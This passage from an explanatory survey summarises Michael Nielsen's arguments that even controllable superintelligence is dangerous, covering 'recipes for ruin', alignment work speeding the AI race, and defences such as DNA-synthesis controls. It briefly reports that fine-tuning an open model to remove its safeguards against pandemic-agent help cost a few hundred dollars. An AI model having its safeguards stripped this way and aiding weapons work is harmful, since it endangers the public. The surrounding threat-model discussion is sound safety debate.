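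If the argument is sound, it supports stopping AI development at least as well as it supports abandoning safety work, since people could be persuaded to stop. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

### Nielsen on aligned AI

Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that people could control superintelligent AI and still not be safe. His first premise, which also underlies his idea of "recipes for ruin", is that deeper knowledge also increases people's power to do harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. A superintelligent AI would make dangerous technologies available to people who could not have developed them alone.

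His second premise is that safeguards do not stay in place everywhere. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to give much more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Armies and governments will also define "safe" in their own ways, and can use the same alignment techniques to build systems that serve their purposes.

Nielsen adds that alignment work speeds up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, which helped start the current race. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he called this an "alignment dilemma" and was torn about whether people should do such work. By 2025 he feared that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something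 similarly bad more likely.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) thinks the best reply to his argument is that AI companies are not the only defence. Governments, with help from AI, can control the equipment that makes DNA, require checks on the sequences people order and investigate suspicious groups. Institutions have usually responded to new dangers as they appeared. Nielsen expects this to work in the short term but fears that superintelligence will arrive too suddenly for institutions to adapt. Experts can also badly misjudge a new technology. Nielsen gives the example of a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons but which yielded 15.

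A commenter on *ASI existential risk reconsidering alignment as a goal* objects that imperfect defences only delay disaster, whereas an aligned superintelligence could protect people permanently. Nielsen thinks permanent protection would require one organisation to dominate everyone else, because other groups would otherwise build superintelligent systems with conflicting aims. Such dominance would replace the danger of misuse with the danger of tyranny, unless governance improved a great deal first.

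Nielsen's own examples suggest that defences outside AI can be quite strong. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and by one historian's account enough sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. AI might supply the competence the cult lacked, but competence is not always enough. At least two people have produced plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons, but as far as Nielsen knows nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get. Controls on DNA synthesis might offer similar protection against engineered viruses, even if an AI had supplied the design. A cyberattack needs no rare material, so defenders would have to rely on secure software and fast recovery.
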